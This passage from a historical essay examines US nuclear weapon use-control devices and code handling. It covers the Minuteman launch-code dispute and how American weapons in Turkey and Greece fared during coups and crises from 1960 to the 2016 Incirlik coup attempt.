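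This took much longer to reach the arsenal than the basic lock did. In mid-1963 the Atomic Energy Commission moved the work from Livermore to Sandia. Stevens recalls that the engineers had no performance specification because nobody had defined the threats or the proper response to them. Stein and Feaver write that the approach had been shown to work by 1964. Sandia finished its development projects by late 1965, but according to Stevens, the technology then went unused for lack of a customer.

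A related feature, command disablement, entered service in 1973 on the Lance warhead. After someone enters a three-digit code, the weapon rapidly destroys some of its own critical parts without spreading radioactive material, and then needs a major rebuild. This works only if someone is there, has time to act and decides to do it. A surprise attack on a storage site might remove all three conditions, so Sandia began to develop active protection, which works automatically.

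### Could a weapons laboratory defeat the best locks?

Stein and Feaver reported a belief that someone with a Category D or F weapon, a set of drawings and the technical ability of an American national laboratory would still be unable to detonate the weapon without the code. Too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass would disable the weapon until a weapons plant had reassembled it.

Official descriptions are more modest. In 1976 Admiral Gerald Miller told a congressional subcommittee that the devices were meant "to reduce the probability of an unauthorized nuclear detonation". Twenty years later DoD was still using the word "delay". The National Nuclear Security Administration's handbook is better evidence because Sandia wrote it for readers with security clearances and had little reason to understate the locks to them. It describes the lock hardware and other passive features as the last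 line of defence once an adversary has the weapon. They are meant to give security forces more time to recover it.

The disagreement is partly about which weapons each description covers. Miller was describing a whole family of devices, some of them attached to older weapons. The handbook's phrase about delay covers features that passively obstruct an attacker, and the handbook treats disablement as an additional layer. Stein and Feaver were describing the newest weapons with everything working. Their description could fit a good lock with a reliable tamper response even if it did not fit the average lock in the arsenal.

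But the handbook also casts doubt on their claim that Category D locks came with this protection. The B28 bomb received a Category D lock when Sandia modernised it in the 1980s but, according to its entry, had no command disablement. Entries for other weapons, such as the Lance warhead, list both features, but a Category D lock did not guarantee that a weapon could be disabled on command. No legible entry lists active protection, though censors may have removed it, so this is weak evidence that it was absent.

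Kane's success is another reason for caution. The codebreakers' two-week failure would have looked like good evidence that the switch was secure, but Kane, a specialist with inside knowledge, then picked it. Stein and Feaver's claim is about this kind of attacker. Sandia presumably tested later designs against such people, and its confidence may have been justified, but no comparable results are public.

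Sensitive information about use control probably won't be released soon. The Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group, which reviewed what the government should keep secret about nuclear weapons, included it among the things to protect. This is sensible because a published weakness could help a thief, but it also means that nobody outside the programme can check the strongest claims. The United States did, however, offer the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. According to Bellovin, the Soviets declined because they preferred to rely on people watching other people.

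Published evidence supports a lower estimate of the locks' strength than Stein and Feaver's. The best locks would very probably stop a rogue crew or a terrorist group, and would at least greatly delay a state. A state with its own weapons plant might also be able to rebuild a disabled weapon, which most host states could not do.

### Who held the codes

A lock's security depends on control of its codes. The codes that the President carries prove that a release order is genuine; they do not unlock any weapon. They have been accidentally mishandled at times, as when Jimmy Carter's were sent to the dry cleaner in his clothes. Miller testified that coded proof of this kind accompanied an order down the chain of command, almost to the weapon.

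The enabling codes are a separate set and have to be kept much closer to the weapons. Bellovin reports that air bases hold them in encrypted form, and he guesses that the release order might carry the decryption key. If so, neither the base's staff nor someone who captured its safe could read the codes until a genuine order arrived. The government distributed the enabling codes fairly widely, though not to the commanders of individual weapons, and held the authorisation codes more closely.

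According to Stevens, the lock's inventors, Cotter and Smith, went to Europe to help military officers work out how to manage the codes and release them after an order from the President. Two other Sandia engineers replaced them when the locks' batteries and battery chargers began to fail. Many officers already resented civilians for forcing the locks on the military. Stevens credits the two engineers with calming some of this resentment by fixing problems on the spot and sending design changes back to Sandia, but he had met retired and serving officers who still held that grudge.

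Crews also had to recode the weapons periodically. Recoding limits the damage from a leak, since a stolen code works only until the next change. But it requires contact with every weapon, and in 1990 crews still had to take aircraft weapons off alert and recode them directly. Sandia was then developing an encrypted lock that would let someone recode all of an aircraft's weapons from one point while the aircraft stayed on alert.

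The handbook reports that the military held more than 20,000 pieces of control equipment in nearly seventy designs, many of them past their intended service life. New equipment had to work with all the old locks, which raised its cost and sometimes limited improvements in security. The military asked for automated code handling in 1980 and received it in 1986.

According to Stevens, the adversary teams at Sandia tested only the protective hardware. He explicitly excludes code management and other administrative procedures from their work, so they would not have tested attacks such as bribing a code clerk.

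### Tight control and surviving an attack

The main dilemma, as Cotter described it in 1987, was that giving the codes to too many people weakened control, while keeping them in only a few places meant an enemy could destroy those places and leave the surviving weapons locked. He wrote that the system's designers gave high priority to the force's survival, and that the system let commanders pass codes out in a crisis and take back control afterwards.

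This was essentially Lemnitzer's worry of 1962, which later technology reduced but did not eliminate. A Category D lock lets commanders release some weapons while keeping others locked, and they can reverse a release by relocking or recoding the weapons. Neither feature helps a unit that can't receive the message. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that no command system can combine the flexibility needed in war with the tight control needed to prevent unauthorised launches. The article gives this as a reason to rely less on limited nuclear strikes, because control would be weakest after the first one.

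Sending a code to a deeply submerged submarine is slow, because the radio signals that reach it carry about one bit per minute. A random six-digit code contains about 20 bits and would take about 20 minutes to send, and a twelve-digit code would take 40. Submarines can receive faster signals nearer the surface, but they are more exposed there. The Navy also had less need for a lock, because an attacker would find a submarine hard to board. It long relied on launch procedures that required much of the crew to take part, and it added coded control to its submarine missiles only by 1997.

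### Destroying weapons and codes in an emergency

Staff at a base about to fall had to deal with both the codes and the weapons. The codes were easier, because they could destroy papers and code equipment quickly, and Air Force instructions put lock codes among the first things to destroy.

The original method for destroying the weapons was explosives. In the 1960s troops had to fetch charges from storage, place them on the weapons, connect them with detonating cord and evacuate friendly forces. Stevens toured American sites in Europe with Carl Walske, a senior Defense Department official who wanted every site to be able to destroy all its weapons promptly on command. Stevens was impressed by how fast the troops worked in drills, but on reflection he was astonished by the damage that actually destroying all the weapons would do to the surroundings.

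The explosions would have scattered radioactive material across an ally's territory. Blowing up one weapon could also have affected others nearby in ways that depended on their design. In 1964 the Army became concerned about destroying many weapons at one storage site. Sandia offered a firing network that would set off the charges with delays between them, but no one accepted the offer.

These drawbacks matter when the threat is seizure by the host country. An American officer might hesitate to contaminate an ally's countryside over an ambiguous movement by its troops. Visible preparations could also provoke the attack they were meant to defeat. In 1966 Jack Howard, who then held Walske's post, asked the weapons laboratories for a less conspicuous way to destroy weapons. Sandia developed a charge that troops could strap to the weapon. A few years later Walske asked for a system that would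 wreck selected components without detonating the weapon's high explosive.

Command disablement largely solved this problem for the weapons that had it. The decision was much easier to make in a few minutes because an officer could ruin a weapon without a large explosion or contamination, and if the alarm turned out to be false, the weapon would only have to be rebuilt.

### The slow fitting of the locks

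Kennedy's advisers had expected to lock every weapon in his chosen programme by August 1964. In July 1964 the Department of Defense (1964) sent McGeorge Bundy a modified schedule for various weapon systems, with requirements running to 1966. The work took even longer than that. Officials found unlocked weapons in 1974, during the crisis between Greece and Turkey. According to Stein and Feaver, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1981 still had only mechanical locks.

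In 1990 the National Nuclear Security Administration's handbook still reported that a third of the nuclear weapons deployed overseas had no permissive action links, and Sandia wrote that it was concerned about their vulnerability. Sandia may not have counted mechanical combination locks, since the handbook defines the links as coded devices built into weapons. If so, many of the weapons in that third had locks, but old and weak ones.

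Some weapons lacked Category D locks mostly because old designs stayed in service for so long. Engineers could put the lock into a new design fairly easily, but a thirty-year-old shell or bomb might have no room for it. When Sandia modernised the B53, a large strategic bomb, in the late 1980s, it improved the bomb's safety but did not attempt to add a better lock, because the schedule was short and only a limited number of wires passed through the sealed case. Sandia also had a plan to upgrade the W33 shell's lock, but the plan was on hold and nobody had authorised the shell's retirement.

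The mechanical locks were also on some of the weapons that an enemy could most easily have captured, while a bomb in a guarded vault far to the rear might have a much better lock. The W48 shell, for example, was small enough to fit a 155-millimetre artillery gun and had no command disablement. Its range was only about 14.6 kilometres, so troops would have had to take it close to the fighting.

### The dispute over the Minuteman zeros

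The most famous story about nuclear codes concerns Minuteman intercontinental missiles in the United States. Bruce Blair, who served as a launch officer for them in the early 1970s, told it in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004). He wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the locks to eight zeros so that they would not hinder a wartime launch. Crews had to confirm, he wrote, as part of their checklist, that nobody had accidentally dialled in anything else. An eight-digit code has 100 million possible values, but it gives no protection against crews who already know it.

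Blair had recently told this to Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, who believed he had personally made sure the locks were installed. According to Blair, McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

The Minuteman lock was a coded panel in the underground launch centre that controlled whether the missile would accept a launch command. The handbook lists the warheads themselves as having no permissive action link. Blair still used that name for the panel, and it was supposed to do a similar job.

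The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Pentagon whether the story was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. A Minuteman manual in force in June 1973 shows a panel with eight thumbwheels and instructs crews to leave them at 00000000 "under normal conditions". Blair found no step in the launch checklist for entering a code; a crew member turned a switch beside the thumbwheels. This suggests that the zeros were not just a resting position from which a crew would dial in the real code in a war. The March 1978 checklist does include a step for entering a code, and Blair says it is the first in a series going back to 1962 to mention unlock codes.

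Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 is even stronger evidence. It describes a programme to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them and sending it with the launch order instead. So before the change, the crews already had what they needed to enable the missiles.

The military's denial might be defensible on some narrow definition of a code, but it does not address the more important charge that crews needed no outside code to launch. Blair's evidence for that charge is convincing. The start of the period is less certain. Media reports dated the zeros from 1962, but the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding on locks for these missiles.

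Blair had campaigned for working locks after he left the Air Force in 1974, and in 1977 he co-wrote an article warning that terrorists might seize a launch centre. According to the official history, however, the change came that year because Strategic Air Command wanted to let one of the two officers on duty sleep, and so could no longer rely on them to watch each other.

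## Turkey and Greece, 1960 to 1975

American officials had to handle several crises in host countries without being able to rely on the locks, which took so long to reach the weapons. Four of these crises involved Turkey, and the one in 1974 also involved Greece. Censors have removed important passages from some records, but the rest gives a fair picture of what officials feared and how they responded.

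### The Turkish coup of May 1960

The first American nuclear bombs arrived in Turkey in February 1959, and warheads for the Honest John, an unguided rocket with a range of 12 miles, followed in May, according to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington. The electromechanical lock was still a laboratory project a year later, so it could not have protected any of these weapons when they arrived.

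Turkish officers overthrew their government early on 27 May 1960. In a telegram that day, reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the American ambassador estimated that about 50 people had died in Ankara and reported no sign of hostility to the United States. That morning, a member of the new military council had promised the embassy that Turkey would keep its NATO commitments.

Staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy were less reassured. After the committee's inspection tour at the end of the year, they told State Department officials that the leaders of an army coup might seize a poorly protected weapon and use it to threaten their rivals or the government. They called this "a real threat in Turkey". A lock would have stopped coup leaders from detonating the weapon, but they could still have used it to make threats if their rivals did not know it was unusable.

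The staff also said that Turkey had been so unstable during the coup that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, twice almost ordered all the weapons out. Norstad disputed this after seeing a record of the meeting. He said the committee had asked what precautions the command took during the coup, and someone had answered matter-of-factly that officers had checked that the routine evacuation plans were up to date. He said he had not known about the check at the time.

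Even in Norstad's version, officers reviewed the evacuation plans at the time of the coup, and the coup was probably part of the reason. The two versions differ on how close he came to ordering an evacuation. Norstad knew his own intentions better than the staff, who were repeating what they had heard, but he had a reason to play down a story that made his command look precarious.

Norstad's opinion of the new rulers also fits his denial. He visited Turkey in late July and met all 38 members of the ruling committee. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from August records that he found them bright, loyal and well disposed towards the United States. He wanted Washington to provide about $10 million to help them retire surplus senior officers. But this was two months after the coup, and he may have been more worried in May. The National Security Council was more cautious and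 warned that the new leaders might be more independent and look more closely at how Americans used Turkish bases.

Turkish forces were also poorly prepared to use a nuclear weapon in 1960. Some pilots spoke such weak English that their instructors took them off nuclear training to study it, and Turkey had not yet built the bomb store planned for Eskişehir air base. A faction that seized a bomb would have had trouble finding people who knew how to use it. This protection was temporary, because the training programme was teaching Turkish forces to use the weapons.

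The weapons stayed in Turkey. As far as the documents show, the United States responded to the coup only by checking the evacuation plans and establishing good relations with the officers who had taken power.

### The Jupiter order of October 1962

Henry Owen of the State Department opposed sending Turkey Jupiter missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union. In early 1959 he warned that Washington could not easily recall them "if an irresponsible Turkish government came to power", and that Turkey would have a lasting ability to start a general war by mistake. Kennedy's administration considered cancelling the deployment but went ahead, largely because the Turks objected to cancellation.

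In July 1961 Chester Bowles, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to make sure that Turkey could never use the Jupiter missiles without American cooperation. According to Meyer (1961), *Control Mechanisms for IRBM's in Turkey*, McNamara replied that he accepted the Joint Chiefs' view that the best feasible controls were already going into effect, and that a committee would study improvements. These controls were probably the two-key system and similar measures. A squadron of 15 Jupiters became operational at Çiğli air base in March 1962. Kennedy gave Jupiters first priority for locks that spring, but those in Turkey still had none when the Cuban missile crisis began in October.

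Kennedy mainly feared that if the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might strike the Jupiter sites in reprisal, and the crews might take this for the start of a general war and fire. This could happen even if the allies were loyal. He asked for new orders forbidding any launch without his personal authorisation, even after a Soviet attack. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, the Joint Chiefs opposed any further steps.

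The next day Kennedy asked Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, whether the orders had gone out. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* gives their exchange. Nitze said the Chiefs considered the existing instructions sufficient and thought a new message would compromise them. He also passed on their point that a Soviet attack on NATO required immediate execution of the "EDP". Kennedy asked what that was, and Nitze told him it was the European Defense Plan, "which is nuclear war". Nitze insisted that nothing could go ahead without a presidential order, but Kennedy told him to have the instruction sent again.

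The order survives in two versions that differ on what should trigger destruction. McNamara told the Joint Chiefs on the afternoon of 22 October that the Americans were not to release the warheads if the missiles came under attack, and were to destroy the warheads if they were "in danger of being taken by our angry allies". This wording is in the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 22*, handwritten in 1976. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent the actual message to the American commander in Europe. It prohibited firing without the President's specific authorisation and instructed American custodians, in the event of an attack, to "destroy or make inoperable" any weapon that someone tried to fire.

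As History News Network quotes it, Taylor's message covers an attempt to fire a missile but not an attempt to carry off a warhead, so it is narrower than what McNamara said Kennedy wanted. The State Department lawyer who reviewed the military's plans in 1961 had noticed much the same gap in them. The standing orders, or the part of the message that History News Network leaves out, may have covered seizure. If neither did, an officer at Çiğli who saw Turkish soldiers loading a warhead onto a truck would have had to guess what Kennedy wanted.

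The order also relied on the custodians to recognise an unauthorised launch attempt, possibly while under Soviet attack, and wreck the weapon in time. Kennedy was worried about the custodians too, because a Jupiter launch needed an American to turn a key. With a coded lock and the code held elsewhere, a frightened crew could not have launched even if both the Americans and the Turks wanted to.

The missiles did not stay long enough for locks to matter much. The Wilson Center recounts that Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, told the Soviet ambassador in the secret settlement of the crisis that the Jupiters would leave Turkey in four or five months. Dismantling began in April 1963, and Wiesner had not expected the missiles to have locks before June.

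Removing the Jupiters strained relations with Turkey. McNamara misled the Turkish defence minister, İlhami Sancar, by telling him that Washington had refused to discuss trading them for the missiles in Cuba. Sancar answered that the real problem was Turkey's confidence in the United States. McNamara offered Polaris missiles on submarines in the Mediterranean as a replacement and pointed out that they were better weapons. They also had no host state, so no Turkish government could seize them.

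### The Cyprus war of 1974

In the summer of 1974 the United States had nuclear weapons in both Greece and Turkey, and the two countries were close to war. On 15 July the military junta in Athens organised a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island five days later. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned that an incident could set off a full-scale conflict between the two allies. In such a conflict, American custodians in each country would have been guarding weapons that their host might want to use against the other.

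The fullest account of the American response is the Department of Defense's history *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*. When Turkish troops landed on Cyprus, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ordered the US European Command to begin an operation whose description censors have blacked out. The legible end of the sentence mentions "aircraft in Greece and Turkey" and then "from surface-to-air missiles in Greece". Some of NATO's anti-aircraft missiles carried nuclear warheads at the time, so he most likely ordered nuclear weapons taken off alert aircraft in both countries and off anti-aircraft missiles in Greece.

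Unloading the aircraft dealt with the danger that had most alarmed Holifield's committee in 1960, that an armed allied aircraft could simply take off. A commander who wanted a bomb would then have had to break into the store and load it onto an aircraft. That takes much longer than scrambling an armed one and is much harder to pass off as a misunderstanding, but it would have remained possible as long as the bombs were in the country.

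Schlesinger then received reports that Turkey was not fully cooperating with "U.S. efforts". The legible text of the history does not specify which efforts. If they included unloading the aircraft, Turkish units may have slowed the operation.

Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told the British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, that the nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey "had been secured". This could mean that American troops had unloaded the aircraft, reinforced the guards or moved the weapons to safer sites. Given Schlesinger's order, they most likely unloaded the aircraft, and they may have taken the other steps too. Kissinger's remark is weak evidence that anyone took weapons out of either country.

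Officials may have considered withdrawing the nuclear weapons. On 21 July Schlesinger and Kissinger debated a proposal that censors have almost entirely redacted. One surviving remark is that the Soviets would have to know about it in advance and would regard it as "quite a plum". Withdrawing nuclear weapons from NATO's southern flank would fit that description. Schlesinger persuaded Kissinger, but only temporarily. That afternoon Washington gave both governments twelve hours to accept a cease-fire, and both accepted. Censors have also redacted what Washington threatened to do if they refused.

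In his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004), former Secretary of the Air Force Thomas Reed writes that during an armed conflict between two NATO members, Defense Secretary Schlesinger discovered that many of the tactical nuclear weapons had no permissive action links. Reed says Schlesinger also learned that some of the two countries' military commanders wanted the weapons. Reed does not name the countries, but in 1974 they were almost certainly Greece and Turkey.

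The discovery is believable, because later official figures also show many American weapons overseas without modern locks. The claim about the commanders is harder to judge, because Reed published it thirty years later and wanting a weapon could mean anything from formally requesting one to planning to take one. Even a plan would not be an attempted seizure, but the claim is the closest any of these episodes comes to evidence that officers in a host country wanted the bombs for themselves.

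Greece's junta collapsed within days, and a civilian government took over. On 14 August, as Turkey resumed its offensive, the new prime minister, Constantine Karamanlis, pulled Greek forces out of NATO's command structure. Greece kept its seat in the Nuclear Planning Group. The handover procedure required NATO commanders to authorise Greek units' nuclear missions, but those units no longer answered to them.

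### The White House discussion of August 1975

Congress cut off military sales and aid to Turkey from 5 February 1975, over President Gerald Ford's objections, because Turkey had used American-supplied arms in Cyprus. On 24 July the House of Representatives voted 223 to 206 against easing the ban. That afternoon, according to a White House record of their meeting, Schlesinger told Ford he expected to start losing the bases in Turkey the following week. Turkey promptly cancelled its 1969 defence agreement with the United States and halted American operations at four major intelligence sites and a navigation station. It let Incirlik air base stay open, but only for NATO work.

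On 9 August Schlesinger and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, went to see Ford about the nuclear weapons. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) has many deletions, including the names of the sites, but it records Schlesinger telling Ford that the Americans had only a small guard and that the host was responsible for general security. He said this had not been a problem and should not become one "unless Turkey decides to do something". The country that might seize the weapons therefore also provided most of the force protecting them.

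Brown worried about a clash that neither government intended. When Turkey took over the American facilities, he said, "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", presumably the weapon stores. The American in charge of such a site was a captain or major who had discretion to start shooting if he could not reach his superiors. Brown wanted to restrict that discretion except in an obvious raid. He had in mind a case in which a local commander, apparently Turkish, exceeded his authority and the two governments needed time to sort it out.

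Schlesinger had drafted new instructions that would not require the guards to resist by force in some circumstances, though the exact circumstances are redacted. In one contingency, he said, "we would not fight" but would tell the Turkish government that there must be a mistake "and get them out". The National Security Archive takes "them" to mean the weapons, so that the plan would be to withdraw the bombs under a diplomatic pretext. The word could just as easily refer to Turkish intruders. Washington would then be treating an incursion as an error by local troops and asking Ankara to remove them, so that Turkey could back down without embarrassment. Schlesinger's next sentence slightly supports this second reading, because "them" clearly means the Turks there. He hoped to avoid a "nasty incident" that might lead them to seize all the areas.

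He was not willing to give up the weapons to keep the peace. He described leaving something, almost certainly the weapons, "in the hands of locals" as the worst case, worse than an American action whose description the censors have deleted. So the guards needed to hold their fire during a misunderstanding but stop a real seizure, and a captain whose telephone was dead might have only a few minutes to decide which he was facing.

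A good lock would have made that decision easier. If intruders could not use a weapon for days, the captain could more safely hold fire while the two governments talked, and an American force might still recover the weapon. Holding fire was much riskier with an old mechanical lock or none. The legible parts of the memorandum do not mention locks, though Ford's advisers may have discussed them in a deleted passage.

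Brown was not very worried about one site, whose name censors removed, because it had a lot of activity and the officer there could get help. He worried more about "isolated bases." Incirlik was the largest American air base in Turkey, so it fits his description of the safer site, although the National Security Archive suggests that the concern may have been about Incirlik.

The Americans and Turks already had joint instructions for destroying the weapons. These presumably made Turkish troops less likely to misread preparations for destruction as an attack. They also meant that a Turkish force planning a seizure would know what the guards intended to do.

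Changing the guards' instructions was also politically awkward. The Joint Committee had approved them, so any revision had to go through its leading senator, John Pastore, who had earlier briefed Ford on the problem. Ford suspected that some members of Congress would use a request for changes as an excuse for another step, whose description the censors have deleted. He asked for at least 24 hours to think. Brown said that the Turks had acted "very responsibly" so far. According to the National Security Archive, the Turkish government never moved against the weapons.

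### Why no host is known to have seized a weapon

No published record shows Turkey or Greece trying to take an American nuclear weapon in any of these crises. Locks can't explain much of this, because there were none in Turkey in 1960 or on the Jupiters there in 1962, and Schlesinger found many weapons without them in 1974. It is unclear how many of the weapons in Turkey had locks in 1975.

In 1966 a science officer at the American embassy reported that General Refik Tulga, who had taken part in the 1960 coup, and a physics professor had sought a government research agency's help with a Turkish atomic weapon. The ambassador thought it more likely that Turkey wanted to be ready in case other countries acquired nuclear weapons, and the project apparently went no further.

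Dependence on the United States is a better explanation. Washington supplied 90 percent of the Turkish military's equipment. After the embargo began, the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that Turkey's air force would stop being an effective fighting force in about six months. A government that seized a nuclear weapon could have expected to lose this support for good, along with NATO's protection against the Soviet Union.

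Turkey also had a safer way to put pressure on Washington. When it closed the intelligence sites, the United States lost about 15 percent of its information on Soviet missile tests. Congress partly lifted the embargo in October 1975, after enough members concluded that it would not change Turkey's position. Schlesinger complained that the Turks had learned "their blackmail power over U.S. facilities".

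These explanations would not hold for a host that had already decided to break with its ally, or for a regime too desperate to care about the consequences, as the Greek junta may have been in its last days. In July 1974 it seized an American merchant ship towing ten barges of munitions, three of them bound for Turkey, and unloaded the cargo in Greece. The junta was willing to take American weapons by force when it expected a war, though these were conventional and ready to use.

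## Incirlik air base and the Turkish coup attempt of July 2016

By July 2016 the United States had far fewer nuclear weapons in Turkey than during the Cold War, and they had better locks. All of them were at Incirlik air base, near the southern city of Adana. Unofficial estimates put the number at about 50 B61 bombs. On the night of 15 July, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The rebels had help from inside Incirlik, Turkish police arrested the base's Turkish commander, and the base went about a week without mains electricity. The congressional committee that toured Europe in 1960 had worried about much the same situation.

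### The night of 15 July and the week that followed

Incirlik was already tense before the coup attempt. Turkey had let the United States fly air strikes against Islamic State from the base since July 2015. Early in 2016, the Defense Department evacuated the families of Americans at the base because of terrorist threats. In April, according to *America's Nukes Aren't Safe in Turkey Anymore* (Lewis, 2016), two members of a local right-wing group tried to throw a sack over an American airman's head. This happened on the base, about a kilometre from the perimeter around the nuclear weapons.

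*Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Sisk, 2016) is the fullest account of the coup night. It draws on interviews that Americans at the base gave to two newspapers, and gives the order of events but few exact times. A Turkish aircraft took off from Incirlik to refuel the F-16s that would bomb the parliament in Ankara. Colonel David Trucksa, who commanded an American air group, learned of the coup when a subordinate told him to turn on the television. Some of his aircraft were still over Turkey, Iraq and Syria. While he was considering what to do if someone attacked the base, the power failed, including in the control tower that was supposed to guide the aircraft back.

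Emergency generators got the tower working again. Master Sergeant Derrick Goode banged on doors to wake people, and by daybreak the base was on full alert. Officials in Washington knew little, and one at the Pentagon said, "The people we talk to just aren't picking up the phone."

On Saturday 16 July, Turkey closed the airspace. According to WGBH (2016), the Turks also sealed off Incirlik for several hours and let no flights leave, which stopped the American strikes. Doğan Eskinat, a spokesman for Erdoğan's office, called the closure temporary. In Fortune's *U.S. Resumes Anti-ISIS Airstrikes From Turkish Base* (2016), he said the government first wanted to be sure nobody would use the base for more attacks on civilians or government buildings.

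As the coup collapsed, the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, asked the Americans for asylum. They refused, reportedly telling him they could not help because Incirlik was Turkish soil. Turkish police then arrested him and detained ten or eleven other service members from the base (reports differ on the number).

American air operations resumed on Sunday 17 July, still on generator power. Over the next few days Turkish police occasionally drove onto the base to arrest someone. Goode said the police never questioned Americans or searched American facilities, and that food and water never ran short.

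Sources disagree about when the power cut began and how long it lasted. Woolf (2016), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*, a briefing for Congress, wrote that the government cut the power after the coup had failed and left it off for "nearly a week". But Trucksa, who was there, remembered losing power on the first night. Nieves Camacho (2016), in *Day or night, 39th SFS shield Incirlik*, an Air Force article, gives the length as both a week and eight days. Both figures are probably right, because power came back on Friday 22 July, according to WGBH, so the outage lasted about seven days but fell on eight calendar dates.

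Later in July, Turkish citizens protested outside the base and called for its closure. Erdoğan accused General Joseph Votel, who led American forces in the Middle East, of siding with the plotters, which Votel denied. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then flew to Turkey and received assurances that the United States would keep its access to Incirlik.

No plotters, police or protesters are known to have tried to get into the nuclear vaults, so the coup attempt did not test the coded locks. The locks may have made the bombs less tempting, but the plotters would have had little use that night for even a nuclear bomb without a lock. They needed to take control of Ankara and Istanbul within hours, and for that they needed fighter jets, tanks and fuel.

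### The layers around the bombs

Incirlik has Turkish and American commands. Rofer (2016) pointed out in *Are Nuclear Weapons Stored in Turkey Under Threat?* that the outermost fence probably had Turkish guards. Rofer had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for 35 years but had no special knowledge of Incirlik. On the night of the coup attempt, the Turkish forces at the base answered to a general whom the government later accused of taking part.

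American troops guarded the nuclear area inside the base. Contractors had strengthened that area's perimeter in 2015 with double fences, lighting, cameras and intrusion detectors. During the power outage, the American security squadron stayed on heightened alert and manned every section around the clock. The main hardship seems to have been the heat, and forty or fifty people at a time lay down to cool off in the few buildings that had generators.

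The bombs were in underground vaults inside the aircraft shelters. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe* (Kristensen, 2005) describes the system using declassified documents. The Air Force once kept its bombs in Europe together in a fenced compound of storage bunkers. In 1976 the Sandia laboratory began studying how to protect them better, which eventually led to spreading them among the shelters. Each vault is a steel structure in a reinforced concrete pit under the shelter floor and can hold four bombs on two levels. A motor raises the vault so that crews can reach the bombs, then lowers it to close it. The floor slab is about 16 inches thick, and sensors in the concrete detect attempts to break in.

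Incirlik's vaults were the last in Europe to be finished, in April 1998. Kristensen counted 25 of them, while Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) give 33. The higher figure may be a mistake, since the 2005 report gave 33 as the number at Lakenheath. According to *Urgent*, Kristensen's October 2019 article for the Federation of American Scientists, the 2015 perimeter encloses 21 of the shelters. The vaults in those shelters could hold 84 bombs, but he thought each normally held about two.

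An intruder who opened a vault would find bombs that are 12 feet long, weigh about 700 pounds each and have coded locks. In November 2001 the Air Force began using a new system to manage the codes for its B61s in Europe. To protect the codes against interception, the system encrypts them from end to end, even while crews are recoding the weapons.

As a last resort, the guards could disable the bombs without causing a nuclear explosion. Informed Comment (2019) describes two methods: destroying a bomb's electrical components or detonating its chemical explosive. In the worst case, American forces could blow up the weapons or the buildings that hold them. It is not publicly known how long the guards would need to disable 50 bombs in about 20 shelters, or whether they could do it without first raising the vaults.

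The table shows what each layer would need in a crisis like that of July 2016. Some entries are inferences from how the equipment works.

| Layer | Outside electricity | Turkish cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Outer fence and gates | Of little importance | Essential, if Turkish troops guard them |
| American guards | Not needed | Needed for supplies in a long blockade |
| Inner lights, cameras and sensors | Needed, unless generators run them | Needed for fuel in a long blockade |
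| Vaults | Needed to raise them, unless generators do it; probably not to keep them shut | Not needed |
| Coded locks | Not needed | Not needed |
| Disabling bombs in place | Perhaps needed to open the vaults | Not needed, if the guards still hold the shelters |
| Flying the bombs out | Perhaps needed to open the vaults | Needed for the runway and airspace |

Losing mains power probably did little to endanger the bombs in the short term. A vault that loses power while lowered should stay lowered, which hinders a thief as much as its owner. Generators kept the most important equipment running, and the guards stayed at their posts.

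The closed airspace mattered more because no aircraft could leave on 16 July, when Washington had most reason to want the bombs out. The Americans could still have guarded or wrecked the bombs, but they could not have flown them out without Turkish consent or a serious confrontation. A plan to evacuate weapons from foreign soil is therefore least dependable when the host is the threat.

### Whether the United States should have removed the bombs

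People began arguing within days about whether to remove the bombs. Much of the argument concerned theft by rebels or terrorists, though people disagreed less about that risk than the headlines made it seem. Rofer examined each layer of security and concluded that the coup attempt posed little danger to the bombs. Thieves would have to find the right fenced area, fight their way in, open a vault and move a heavy bomb, all while under fire. They would then need perhaps weeks or months to defeat the lock, while well-equipped forces hunted them.

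Several people who wanted the bombs removed conceded this point. The War Zone's *Leaving Nuclear Weapons In Turkey Is Just Poor Strategy* calls theft from the vaults unlikely. More than a year after the coup attempt, the Arms Control Association reported that advocates of removal saw no imminent danger of theft or unauthorised use, but thought the risk had grown and that Erdoğan's hostility to the United States made it unacceptable.

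Rofer set out to answer only the question of theft. She wrote that she could not fully address the possibility of forces loyal to the Turkish government overrunning the storage area, partly because the relevant information was classified. She also thought Lewis had made a "compelling case" for removing the weapons.

Her reasoning depends heavily on soldiers pursuing the stolen bomb. A lock that holds for some weeks protects the bomb very well if they recover it within a day or two. Woolf's briefing contains the same argument. Woolf reported speculation that a determined group with inside help might get into the vaults, disable the locks and possibly use a weapon. Others replied that the group would have to do this while American and NATO forces were using every necessary means to get the weapon back, and Woolf judged the chance of success "extremely low".

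If the Turkish government held the bombs, US forces trying to recover them would have to attack a NATO member on its own territory. The United States might do so, and that prospect would presumably deter most Turkish governments, but it could also negotiate. Turkish engineers could then work on bypassing the locks for as long as the negotiations lasted. This supports the advocates of removal on this point, because the delay a lock provides is worth much less when no force is on its way to recover the bombs.

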